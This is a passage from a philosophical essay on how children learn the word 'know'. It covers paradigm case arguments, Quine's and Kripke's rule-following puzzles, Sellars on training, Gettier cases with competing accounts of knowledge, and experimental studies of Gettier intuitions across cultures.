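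Kevin Lynch, the encyclopedia's author, replies that it is unclear where anyone has learned this outside a philosophy class. He proposes asking speakers what they meant. Someone who reports a miracle will agree that he meant a god had intervened. But someone who says Debora married of her own free will probably would not agree that he meant her decision was not determined by anything in the past.

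The objection has more force against "know", because speakers plainly accept one criterion, that what someone knows must be true. The father's first example failed this test, but an example in which someone really is sitting on a chair passes it.

To exclude the person on the chair, sceptics need a stricter criterion, for example that people know something only if they can rule out every way of being wrong about it. Malcolm's kitchen story gives them some support. In it, a man claims to know from the smell, without lifting the lid, that carrots are cooking. Malcolm said that you could fault him if you had learned from experience that cooking carrots smell like cooking turnips, because the smell alone would not entitle him to be certain, whatever was in the pot. Most people would accept this criticism. Sceptics then say that seeing a chair resembles dreaming of one just as the smell of carrots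 resembles that of turnips, so we should reach the same verdict about the person on the chair.

Defenders of the ordinary use can answer that the cases differ. Cooks have confused the two smells, and anyone who is unsure can lift the lid. People withdraw "know" when they learn of a mistake that is likely in the circumstances and that someone could check for. They don't normally withdraw it because of a possibility that no check could rule out, such as the possibility that the father only dreamed he checked the basket.

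This is evidence about what "know" requires, and it favours the defenders, but it is not decisive. A person who has never considered the dream argument might hear it and agree that he had claimed too much. Lynch notes that both sides need evidence for their claims about ordinary concepts, and that some philosophers would want surveys rather than the opinions of fluent speakers.

### Errors of fact and errors of language

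*Being and Being Called* (Marconi 2009) raises the more general problem that a name isn't correct just because people use it. People often call spiders "insects", for example, but spiders are not insects. Gellner had made a similar point about a man whom everyone calls Tommy. In a society that keeps birth registers, his real name may be Theodosius, and the difference could matter a great deal if Theodosius has inherited money or is suspected of bigamy.

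Malcolm's slogan, "ordinary language is correct language", sounds like a denial of this. He explained it by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. One is a mistake of fact. Suppose Jones and Smith see an animal in some distant bushes, and Jones says it is a wolf while Smith says it is a fox. When it comes out, Jones sees that it has the characteristics of a fox and admits that he was wrong.

Now suppose the animal is in plain view and they agree about its size, colour and everything else, but Jones still calls it a wolf. He has made a mistake of language, because he is wrong about what English speakers call such an animal. Finally, suppose Jones admits that everyone calls such animals foxes, but insists that everyone is wrong and the correct word is "wolf". Malcolm thought this absurd. It is enough to tell Jones that people don't call it that.

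The slogan therefore means that if nobody is mistaken about the facts, the correct word for something is the one people ordinarily use. Popular opinions can still be false. The parents who spoke of a miracle, for example, were wrong about what had cured their leader.

Spiders fit this distinction less neatly, because someone can examine a spider closely, count its eight legs and still call it an insect, as many of his neighbours do. Malcolm could say that they are mistaken about how zoologists classify spiders, or that the everyday word "insect" is broader than the zoologist's. Either way, most speakers would let a zoologist correct them, just as Tommy's friends would let the register settle what his name is. There is no such register of what people know, and although philosophers have sometimes offered to correct everyone's use of "know", other speakers have not agreed to defer to them.

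Marconi concludes that paradigm case arguments are invalid, though he finds the reasons that philosophers gave for rejecting them in the 1960s less than compelling. Defenders of the arguments have a further answer to why ordinary use should decide anything, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains by comparing ordinary use to the rule that bishops in chess move only diagonally. One can complain that a rule makes the game slow or dull, but it makes no sense to call it incorrect, because only a move can break a rule. Similarly, English speakers' practice of calling a certain colour "orange" is neither correct nor incorrect, but it determines whether someone who says "this is orange" has spoken correctly. A philosopher who argues that nothing is really orange, while agreeing about how everything looks, is like someone who argues that bishops really move along the ranks.

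However, a word can have more than one established use. Davies, in *How to Use (Ordinary) Language Offensively*, points out that a United Nations official who uses "torture" as the UN defines it is not mistaken just because the United States government defines it differently. Similarly, sceptics could propose a stricter use of "know" instead of claiming to describe the ordinary one. Malcolm later called his 1942 essay "dubious remarks of some years ago". In 1951 he argued instead that philosophers who depart from ordinary use are talking nonsense, but Davies thinks this is no better, because people can give a word a new sense.

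Sceptics can reply this way, but doing so removes most of what made their claim interesting. Perhaps nobody knows where the rabbit is in the stricter sense, but the father was using "know" in its ordinary sense when he said "Now you know where it is", so he and the sceptic no longer disagree.

### Why "know" is a harder case

Jones and Smith could settle what to call the animal because it was standing in front of them and they agreed about everything they saw. Applying "know" also commits people to something that may not be in view. "She knows where the rabbit is" is correct only if the rabbit is where she thinks it is. English speakers have made this a condition of using the word, but their practice doesn't determine where the rabbit is.

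For "know" to apply to someone, what they think must be true, however good their evidence is. If excellent evidence were enough, people sitting on chairs would satisfy the conditions for using the word, and sceptics would have nothing left to doubt. Because truth is also required, whether someone on a chair knows that it is there depends on there being a chair, and information about how people speak cannot establish that.

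Flew's argument therefore works less well for knowledge than for free will. Hardly anyone disputes that some men marry the women they love without threats or pressure. Most of us find it just as plain that people sometimes sit on chairs, but a sceptic who suspects that all experience is a dream will not grant it. The sceptic will accept that people have experiences exactly like sitting on a chair, but these are not paradigm cases of knowing that there is a chair, because a person could have them when no chair was there.

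Parker Ryan comes to a similar conclusion about Malcolm. In her view, his remarks about the chairs show that people properly apply "know for certain" to statements about physical things when they have very good evidence and no reason to distrust it, but they do not show that those statements are true. She thinks Malcolm showed that such expressions have a use, but was wrong to claim that he had also refuted the sceptic. Malcolm and Flew did both accept that a full answer to scepticism also requires finding where the sceptic's reasoning goes wrong.

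The argument works better against someone who accepts that a woman sees and touches a chair in good light but denies that she knows it is there. Here the facts are not in dispute, so he is in the same position as Jones when the fox was in full view. He can say that he is using "know" in a new sense, or try to show that ordinary speakers accept a stricter criterion than their behaviour suggests. Unless he succeeds in showing that, he has misapplied an English word. The argument therefore establishes only that if the world is roughly as people take it to be, they know a great deal about it.

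A child can therefore learn "know" from cases that are not knowledge, provided that they would be knowledge if things were as her teachers believed, and that the teachers withdraw the word when they find that things were otherwise. If a girl holding her rabbit agreed that she was holding it but insisted that she only thought she knew where it was, she would not have learned the word, unless she was joking. Her father could rightly correct her without first refuting the sceptic.

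## Whether past applications settle new ones

The girl has heard her father use "know" about her, her mother and a mouse in a picture book. Tomorrow he may ask her whether the cat knows where the rabbit is, or whether anybody knows how many stars there are. According to the second step of the argument, she has learned the conditions for using the word from the cases she has met, so she can work out whether it applies in the new ones. But the old cases fit many different conditions, which may lead to different answers about the cat and the stars.

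### Quine's rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language without an interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past, and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes whenever there is a rabbit and no whenever there isn't. In the passage reproduced in *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine points out that the word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a stage of one and some attached parts, so the speaker would give the same answers whichever of these the word meant.

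Quine thought the linguist could not settle the translation by pointing twice at one rabbit and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before, because he would first have to translate "same", which he could also do in more than one way. A linguist who settles on "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker is enough like him to have a short word for rabbits but not for their stages. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses this view under the name "inscrutability of reference".

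A child has the same problem when someone points to a thing and names it, as with Wittgenstein's "tove". Hacquard (2022) suggests in *Being pragmatic about syntactic bootstrapping* that infants may divide up what they see much as adults do, and so prefer "pigeon" to "pigeon or bus" as the meaning of a new word. This would help them more with "pigeon" than with "know".

Quine also noticed that people can learn the same use of a word in different ways. A man who cannot tell red from green may learn to call the right things "red" from their brightness, shape and setting, because other people reward him when he gets it right. Likewise, one child might decide whether someone "knows" something by checking whether that person is right, and another by noticing whether adults agree. The two children could apply the word to the same people for years, and the difference between them would show only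 when the adults were wrong.

### Plus and quus

Wittgenstein described a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), presenting it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

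Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but he suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different operation, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer you have ever given to an addition problem fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic admits that it is wild to suggest that you meant quus, but he says that if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false. He grants that you may remember everything you have ever said, done or thought, and asks what in all of it makes it true that you meant plus.

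The sceptic can also reinterpret the method you say you learned for adding. Suppose you say that you count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. He replies that by "count" you meant "quount", which is like counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. If you explain "count" by a further rule, he can reinterpret that rule as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that Kripke's sceptic considers and rejects, among them mental images, the simplicity of plus and the workings of calculating machines.

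The sceptic can also reinterpret "know". Perhaps it requires truth for claims about things nearer than the Moon, but only confidence for claims about things further away. If the girl has only heard people talk about rabbits and grandmothers, nothing she has heard rules this out. If she says that "know" *always* requires truth, the sceptic will ask what she meant by "always" and "truth". A definition therefore only moves the problem to other words. For this reason, Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* takes the main problem to be about basic rules, such as those for "smooth" or "game", which people follow without being able to define the words.

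### Why dispositions do not give correctness

An obvious reply is that what you meant depends on what you *would* have said. Nobody had asked you for 68 + 57, but if someone had, you would have answered 125. Philosophers call such a tendency a *disposition*. Horwich's account of "true" also relies on people's disposition to accept the equivalence schema.

In *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, Guardo distinguishes three objections Kripke raised to this reply. People are disposed to make mistakes, their dispositions do not cover every case, and a disposition concerns what someone will say, not what she should say.

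The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the first objection with a man who never carries when he adds, so he gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. If his dispositions fixed what he means by "+", his answer would be correct. People also misapply "know" every day. The girl's father is disposed to say "you know where it is" whenever she sounds sure and he has no reason to doubt her. If that disposition fixed what he meant by "know", his first remark would have been correct, even though the rabbit wasn't under the bed.

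He was also disposed to take the remark back once she had looked, so a defender of dispositions might count only the answers that people would give in good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such proposal, made by Jared Warren in 2020. On this proposal, a speaker means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she faces more questions. In a normal situation she isn't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired, a condition that can be stated without mentioning what she means. The objection is that an unimpaired speaker might still mean some quus-like operation and be answering wrongly. To exclude this, Warren would have to define "normal" to include her meaning addition, which is what he set out to explain.

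"Know" brings a further difficulty, because good conditions for applying it have to include being right about the facts. The father was sober and wide awake when he made his mistake, but he lacked the information that the rabbit had gone. If the defender says that the speaker must know the facts, he is using the word he was trying to explain. He could instead require the speaker to have made every possible check, but surviving every check may not be the same as being true.

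The second objection is that a person's dispositions don't cover every case, since some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing the end of them. Simon Blackburn answers that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could keep its present nature on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she can do so with the brain she has.

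Kripke considered the third objection fundamental. He called the relation between what you meant and what you go on to say "normative, not descriptive". If you meant plus, you should say 125, even if you are tired and will say 115. Other philosophers deny that meaning creates obligations. Horwich, for instance, thinks the obligation can come instead from the principle that one should believe what is true, including that 68 + 57 is 125. This may answer the third objection, but not the first. Even if meaning creates no obligations, "+" must still have right and wrong answers, and a speaker is disposed to give both.

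### Agreement with other speakers

Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes to the sceptic that no fact about you makes it true that you meant addition by "plus". He holds instead that other people are entitled to say you did if your answers agree with theirs often enough. This practice is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. Someone alone on an island since birth would have nobody to disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

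Blackburn objected that a community faces the same problems as the islander. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that the dispositions of a community's members are finite too, so they fit a quus-like operation as well as they fit plus. And if the islander can't be wrong because nobody corrects him, the same seems to hold for a whole community.

The second point is especially awkward for "know" and "true", because people use these words to acknowledge that everyone may be mistaken. The girl and her father first agreed that she knew where the rabbit was, and later agreed that she hadn't known. If agreement made an application correct, they would have been right the first time and should have said afterwards that she *had* known.

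A defender can answer that speakers need to agree on a procedure, not on every verdict. For "know", the procedure includes checking people's claims and withdrawing the word when a claim fails the check. A whole family can then be wrong, but that is because their procedure already distinguishes being right from being thought right. A child who learns "know" has to learn that distinction too.

John McDowell thinks Kripke's problem arises only if we assume that a person must interpret a rule before following it. On his reading of Wittgenstein, people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, because others have trained them in a custom. But it is not obvious how anyone can train a child to follow a rule she doesn't understand.

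### Sellars on training

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars addressed this question in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. To obey a rule, and not just happen to do what it requires, a learner has to understand it. But the rule has to be stated in a language, so the learner would need to know that language first, and to learn it she would need another.

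Sellars escaped the regress by describing behaviour that fits a pattern because of the pattern, although the person does not intend it to. He called this *pattern-governed* behaviour. In a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he explains that it arises when a tendency to fit the pattern has been "selectively reinforced" and the tendency to depart from it "selectively extinguished". Suppose a toddler's parents are delighted when she says "ball" about a ball and correct her when she says it about an orange. After a while she says it mostly about balls. Her use of the word fits the rule because her parents' reactions shaped it, but only they have the rule in mind.

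Sellars also distinguished rules about what people ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. For example, a clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock can't understand this rule, but its owner can, and he has to keep the clock in order. Similarly, parents may think that a child ought to say "I know" only when she has the right answer. While she is small, they have to teach her to do this. Once she has words like "right" and "ought", she can apply the rule to herself, and one day she may teach it to someone else.

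If Sellars is right, the girl's first uses of "know" can be right or wrong by a standard she doesn't yet grasp. She doesn't have to extract that standard from her own dispositions, which include her mistakes. But Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes her parents' standard one standard rather than another. More training can't settle this, because her parents also had only finitely many lessons. Gauker (2025) similarly complains that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves in language without making clear what these moves are.

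Hannah Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011) argues that a child who continues "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10" differs from a parrot with the same training because the child takes 10 to be what ought to come next. On Ginsborg's view, the child can have this sense of what is appropriate before grasping any rule about adding 2. This plausibly describes two-year-olds who protest "No, apple" when someone calls an apple a biscuit. But having this sense doesn't guarantee that a learner will continue correctly, since Wittgenstein's pupil also had it when he was told to add 2 and wrote 1004 after 1000.

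### Groupings that people find natural

Training works only if the learner generalises from her lessons roughly as her teachers do. David Lewis argued in 1983 that some groupings are more natural than others, whatever people think of them, and that a more natural one is a better candidate for what someone means. Green things, for example, make a more natural group than things that are green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards. Similarly, he argued that addition is a better candidate than quus because addition continues in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quus switches to a different rule.

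Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would apply both to colours and to mathematical operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people know what they mean by "+" without first working out which possible meaning is most natural.

To explain how children learn words, we need only assume that the girl and her father find the same groupings natural. We don't need Lewis's stronger assumption that the world is really divided up that way. If the two of them share these groupings, she is unlikely even to consider that the requirements for "know" might change at the Moon. Kripke's sceptic will say that this explains why people prefer one interpretation, not why it is correct. This objection is fair, but it applies to "table" as much as to "know", so it is no special reason to doubt that children learn epistemic terms.

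The rival hypotheses that matter more in practice are ones a child might well consider, such as that someone can know only what is true, or only what people generally accept. Neither contains an arbitrary switch, and most of what a small child hears people say they know is both true and generally accepted.

### Telling truth from acceptance

An invented example shows how a learner could decide between these two conditions. She hears people say that they know 100 different things. Of these, 95 are both true and generally accepted, such as that milk comes from cows. The other five were generally accepted at the time but later turned out to be false, and in each case the speaker then said, "We thought we knew."

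She can't learn which condition is right from the 95 routine cases, or from 95,000 more like them, because speakers would say "know" under either condition. In the remaining five, she expects different remarks under each condition. If "know" requires truth, speakers should take it back when they discover the mistake. Suppose they do so with probability 0.9, since a few will keep quiet to save face.

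If "know" requires only that people accepted the claim at the time, speakers have no reason to withdraw the word when people later reject the claim. "Fashionable" works this way. People looking at an old photograph say that flared trousers *were* fashionable then, not that "we thought" they were. So suppose that on this hypothesis a speaker withdraws "know" with a probability of only 0.1.

Each withdrawal is then nine times as probable if "know" requires truth. If the five are independent of one another, she can multiply:

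(0.9 ÷ 0.1)⁵ = 9⁵ = 59,049

The evidence favours truth by 59,049 to 1. Even if she had first thought the acceptance condition a thousand times more likely than truth, she would now favour truth by about 59 to 1.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the five withdrawals would favour truth by less than 8 to 1. If all five speakers were reacting to one discovery, or copying whoever spoke first, their withdrawals together might be little stronger evidence than a single one, which favours truth by 9 to 1. People also say things like "In those days everyone knew that tomatoes were poisonous", where "knew" means only that they were convinced. If two of the five speakers had used the word this way instead of withdrawing it, the evidence would favour truth by only 9 to 1.

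But with any numbers like these, a learner gets more from one retraction than from any number of routine applications. So although remarks like "you thought you knew where it was" are rare, a child may not need many if she notices them and can tell what went wrong.

Retractions do not exclude every version of the acceptance condition. On one version, people know only what the speaker accepts *now*. Once the family has looked under the bed, they no longer accept that the rabbit is there, so they would take back "know" on this version too. The girl could learn more from a remark about a possible mistake. If her father says, "I think it's in the basket, but if it isn't, then I don't know where it is", he makes his knowing depend on whether the rabbit is in the basket, not on whether he thinks it is.

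She also cannot learn from a mistake that nobody discovers. If one of her 95 routine claims is false but nobody ever finds out, people will keep saying that they know it, and she will treat it like the claim about milk. Retractions therefore cannot rule out a rival meaning for "true", namely "would survive all checking". The two meanings could differ only over claims that no check could settle, such as Dummett's claim that Jones was brave, and no discovery will ever make anyone retract a remark about those.

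## The difference between using a word and explaining its use

Suppose the girl has heard enough retractions to learn that people can't know what isn't so. A visitor asks her what "know" means, and she says, "It's when you know something." Many adults who never misuse the word would also struggle to explain it. This conflicts with the third step of the argument, according to which anyone who has learned the conditions for using a word can describe them correctly.

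In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle compared people who use a concept well but can't describe it with people who know their way around their own parish but can't draw or read a map of it. He made a similar point in a later essay on ordinary language, where he wrote that "knowing how to operate is not knowing how to tell how to operate." For example, an educated chess player may describe the permitted moves better than an uneducated one, but he doesn't make them any better.

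Fluent speakers also follow rules of grammar that they often can't explain. English speakers say "she knows where it is" but not "she thinks where it is", and few could say why.

Someone who has mastered a word can still explain part of its use. Most adults could tell the girl that nobody can know something false. They can also reject a bad account of a word even if they can't produce a good one. If a dictionary said that to know something is to be sure of it, her father could reject that definition by remembering how sure she was, wrongly, that the rabbit was under the bed.

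### Smith and the ten coins

The best-known example of this is a three-page article. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, began with an account that several philosophers had given in one form or another. It says that a person knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. she believes that p; and
3. she is justified in believing that p.

Roderick Chisholm's version required "adequate evidence" instead of justification, and A. J. Ayer's required "the right to be sure". The account fits the rabbit story well. When the father first said "you know where it is", the first condition failed. If the girl had named the laundry basket as a guess, the third would have failed.

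Gettier argued that someone can meet all three conditions without knowing. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if she is justified in believing one claim and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing the second too.

In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket. Smith reasons:

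1. Jones will get the job, and there are ten coins in Jones's pocket.
2. So the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

In fact Smith will get the job, and he has ten coins in his own pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. So the first claim is false, but the second is true. Smith is justified in believing the second claim because he deduced it from something for which he had strong evidence. Yet Gettier thought it clear that Smith doesn't *know* it, because he bases his belief on the coins in Jones's pocket, when it is the coins in his own that make the claim true.

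*Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that most philosophers who read Gettier's article agreed that such cases were a serious problem for the account of knowledge. Someone who had accepted the account's three conditions could have concluded that Smith knows after all. Most philosophers instead gave up the conditions, because they trusted their judgment that Smith doesn't know more than their description of how they used the word "know". But that judgment didn't give them a replacement for the old account, and Gettier didn't propose one.

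One natural fix is to add that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, which excludes Smith's case. But suppose a traveller looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. He doesn't seem to rely on anything false, yet some philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Many others think he does know, as Turri notes in *A conspicuous art*, so even people who have mastered the word "know" disagree about whether it applies here.

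Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that repairs of this kind will keep failing. If a false belief can meet the extra condition, then a belief could meet it and be false only through bad luck. Adding a separate piece of good luck that makes the belief true produces a new Gettier case. A condition that no false belief could meet would prevent such cases, but it would also exclude most of what people ordinarily say they know, as scepticism does.

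Dudley and Vogel (2024) write in *Knowledge, the concept KNOW, and the word know* that the exchange of new accounts of knowledge and more elaborate counterexamples seems to have reached its "productive limit". Philosophers have responded by asking other questions about the word "know".

### Rival accounts of "know"

Timothy Williamson thinks it was a mistake to search for the missing condition that turns true belief into knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treats knowing as a state of mind in its own right, not as believing with something added. Knowledge requires true belief, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is true belief plus something else. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what to add to being coloured to get red without mentioning red. If Williamson is right, even someone who uses "know" perfectly could not define it in simpler terms. She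 could still say informative things about it, for example that people should assert only what they know.

*Contextualists* hold that the standard for "know" depends on the conversation, somewhat as what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. Suppose the father says at breakfast that he knows the rabbit is in the car, because he remembers putting it there. Later the family is about to leave for a month, and the girl can't sleep without her rabbit. "Do you know it's in the car?" her mother asks. "No," he says, "I'd better check." His evidence hasn't changed. Contextualists say both remarks can be true, because he has to rule out more ways of being wrong in the second conversation. They can explain the appeal of scepticism in the same way. A philosopher who suggests we might be dreaming raises the standard so high that nobody meets it, but this doesn't make what the father said at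 breakfast false.

In a 1946 essay, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961), J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" with saying "I promise". Someone who says "I'm absolutely sure" speaks only for herself, and others can accept or reject what she says. If she says "I know", she gives others her word, so they may rely on it and can blame her if she is wrong. They may also say that they know it, at second hand. When the father tells his wife "I know it's in the car", she can say the same to the girl because he said so.

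Austin thought this explained why people should not say "I know it's in the car, but I may be wrong", just as they should not say "I promise to come, but I may fail". To say "I know", a speaker must have no concrete reason to expect a mistake in that particular case. General human fallibility is not such a reason, and Austin thought it futile to build a theory of knowledge that denies we are fallible.

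"Know" and "promise" seem to differ. If the rabbit isn't in the car, people say that the father didn't know it was, but if he breaks a promise, they still say that he promised. Austin replied that other expressions of this kind differ from one another in the same way. Someone who swears to a falsehood still swore, but someone who guarantees your safety and then lets you down only "said he guaranteed it".

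Austin was discussing only "I know", in the present tense. When the father says "If she knows where it is, she'll fetch it", nobody is giving their word. Austin's comparison therefore accounts for one important use of "know", and any of the other views could include it. Strawson's view that people who call a claim true are agreeing with it has a similar gap, because people also use "true" when they aren't agreeing with anything.

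In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig started from what people need the concept of knowledge for, rather than from cases. He imagined people who depend on one another for information. They have to pick out good informants, people who are likely to be right about a question and whom others can recognise as likely to be right. Some inquirers can tolerate more mistakes than others, so a shared concept will tend to set a standard that doesn't depend on one inquirer's needs. Craig thought a concept designed for this purpose would closely resemble our concept of knowledge. The girl who guesses "the laundry basket" happens to be right, but nobody could have recognised her beforehand as the person to ask. If someone asked Smith about the coins, his answer would be true, but only by a coincidence that nobody could rely on.

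### What observed use could decide

All these conversations fit each view fairly well. Everyone agrees that the father should withdraw "you know where it is" when the rabbit isn't there, and that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. A child who overheard these conversations would need to hear more unusual remarks to choose between the views.

Contextualism makes a testable prediction about whether people take back earlier claims to know something. Someone who says "It's raining here" in Leeds has no reason to take it back when she finds London dry. If "know" works in a similar way, the father who said at breakfast that he knew where the rabbit was can say before the journey that he doesn't know, and still maintain that his earlier remark was true. If he says instead, "What I said at breakfast wasn't true", he is treating the two remarks as contradictory. A contextualist could answer that he has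 failed to notice the change of standard, but people rarely make that kind of mistake about "here".

When people in many countries were asked about cases that differed in how much a mistake would matter, they generally did not treat knowledge as depending on the stakes. This is evidence against the claim that high stakes alone raise the standard for knowledge. Mentioning a possible mistake may have a different effect. Machery and colleagues cite work by Waterman, Gonnerman and Alexander in which a story drew attention to a merely possible situation that would have made someone's belief false. Indian participants were then less likely than American or Chinese participants to say that the person knew.

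Observation bears less directly on Williamson's view. A definition that survived every counterexample would refute it, but the failure to find one might only mean that philosophers haven't looked in the right place. Even if children understand knowledge before belief, as Phillips and his colleagues argued, that wouldn't settle the matter, because a concept learned first can still be defined in terms of one learned later. For example, children learn "Grandma" before "parent", although a grandmother is a parent's mother.

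Craig's view depends most on theory. A complete record of when people say "know" could offer hints about why they need such a word, but it would not by itself show why. The parents in Dudley's Boston recordings often asked questions such as "Do you know where it is?", as one would expect if people used the word to find informants. But parents also ask such questions to test a child, as the mother with the soap powder did. One needs an argument about what people need from one another to conclude that this testing use grew out of the search for informants, rather than the other way round.

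Craig's proposal also suggests that people everywhere should share the concept of knowledge, since everyone needs informants. Machery and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with this, but caution that words translated as "know" might express different concepts in different languages, each requiring more than justified true belief.

### Telling the story in stages

These arguments assume that competent speakers agree about cases such as Smith's. In 2012 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found that people without philosophical training often disagree with philosophers. In one of their stories, Katie leaves her pen on the coffee table and takes a shower. Two burglars break in, and one steals the pen while the other absent-mindedly leaves an identical pen of his own. Participants had to choose whether Katie "really knows" that a pen is on the table or "only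 thinks" so, and 69 per cent chose "really knows".

Turri repeated the experiment with 28 people and got 57 per cent. But he suspected that readers were missing the structure of the story, in which bad luck threatens to make a justified belief false and separate good luck then makes it true. So he wrote stories that unfold on three successive screens, one for each stage.

In one story, Robert puts a rare 1804 silver dollar on display in his library, shuts the doors and tells his guests that there is such a coin in there. On the second screen, a thief has already taken it. On the third, it turns out that a carpenter dropped another 1804 dollar into the mortar of the library fireplace two centuries ago, and that it is still there. After each screen, participants said whether there was an 1804 dollar in the library when Robert greeted his guests. At the end, they chose whether he "really knows"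 or "only thinks he knows" that there is one there. In a control version, his own coin just fell onto the library rug. Turri randomly assigned 52 people to the two versions and tried other stories on other groups.

| Turri's story | Said the person "really knows" |
|---|---|
| Robert's coin falls on the rug (control) | 84% |
| A thief takes Robert's coin, but another is in the fireplace | 11% |
| Zach sees a mule painted as a zebra, but a real zebra is hidden on the same floor | 0% |
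| Katie's pen, original story on one screen | 57% |
| Katie's pen, three screens: one burglar takes it, his apprentice leaves another | 44% |
| Katie's pen, three screens: burglars take it, her husband leaves another | 24% |

Turri concluded that people agree with philosophers once they have seen what matters in the story. The control shows that three screens and repeated questions don't by themselves make people deny knowledge. But participants in the control never had to change their minds about whether there was a coin in the library, while those who read about the thief had to answer yes, then no, then yes. Changing their answers might have made them more reluctant to credit Robert with knowledge.

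The screens also don't explain everything. When Turri split Katie's story across screens but kept the burglars, the share of readers who said she had knowledge fell by only 13 percentage points. The larger drop came when her husband supplied the second pen. Starmans and Friedman objected that such changes go beyond what is needed to turn knowledge into a Gettier case. Turri responded with another experiment, using closely matched stories about a pen shaken off a table by vibrations from passing traffic. He took the results to suggest that it would be very difficult to guide readers equally well on a single screen.

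He also accepts that people see some of these cases differently. If someone has just seen something, many people assume that she still knows it is there for a while afterward, even if luck has intervened. Elsewhere, Turri argues in *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases* that some cases called “Gettier” cases are obvious examples of ignorance and others are obvious examples of knowledge. In *Gettier Cases*, Blouw, Buckwalter and Turri would drop the label because the cases it covers are so different.

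### The same stories in other languages

Philosophers would have less reason to rely on their own sense of how to apply "know" if people from other cultures applied it differently. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob and his friend Jill. Jill had a Buick for years, so Bob assumes that her car is American. It is, but only because she got a Pontiac, another American make, after someone stole the Buick, and Bob hasn't heard about the theft or the new car. Of the 23 students of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, 61 per cent said Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car, while most Western students said he only believes it.

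Several later studies failed to find such differences. Turri showed people in India a staged version of the coin story, in which a dealer had sold Robert a forgery, and only 15 per cent said that Robert knew. But he excluded 54 of the 81 participants for failing comprehension questions. With everyone included, the figure was 33 per cent. His study also differed from the 2001 study in the story, the kind of participant and the presentation, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

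Machery and colleagues went further by surveying people in their own languages. They surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan and analysed the answers of 245, excluding, among others, participants who didn't think the characters' beliefs were justified. Everyone read four stories in the same order, two of which were Gettier cases. In one, Paul learns that a hospital has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash and concludes that his missing wife is in hospital. The patient is another Mary Jones, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. In the other, Luke's colleague Victor fakes a holiday in Las Vegas while another colleague, Monica, secretly goes there. The remaining two stories described a clear case of knowledge and a justified but false belief.

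After each story, participants said whether the character knew the relevant claim. Later they chose between two answers, that the character knows it or that he "feels like he knows" it but doesn't actually know. In the Gettier cases, between 64.9 and 94.6 per cent of each national group chose the second answer.

On the first question, most of the Bengali-speaking Indian participants said that the character knew, and between 32.5 and 37.5 per cent denied it. Machery and colleagues suggest that *jáná*, the usual Bengali translation of "know", can express a concept closer to knowing or one closer to believing. This would explain why the same people answered differently when the second question distinguished the two. The second question may also have led them, since it offered a description of someone who seems to know but doesn't.

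English may have a milder form of the same problem. People who say that everyone once "knew" tomatoes were poisonous don't mean that it was true. Dudley and Vogel stress that one word can express several concepts and serve several purposes, so the answer "yes, she knows" doesn't show by itself which concept the speaker meant. When people give an experimenter different answers, they may be using the word in different senses rather than disagreeing about knowledge.

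The participants in these four countries were mostly undergraduates. *The Gettier Intuition* (Machery 2017) studied the question at 24 sites in 23 countries, with materials in 17 languages. The evidence now favours the view that people in many cultures distinguish knowledge from justified true belief, at least in some cases, but it doesn't show that those cases are the same in every culture.

### Whether "true" can mean fitting the evidence

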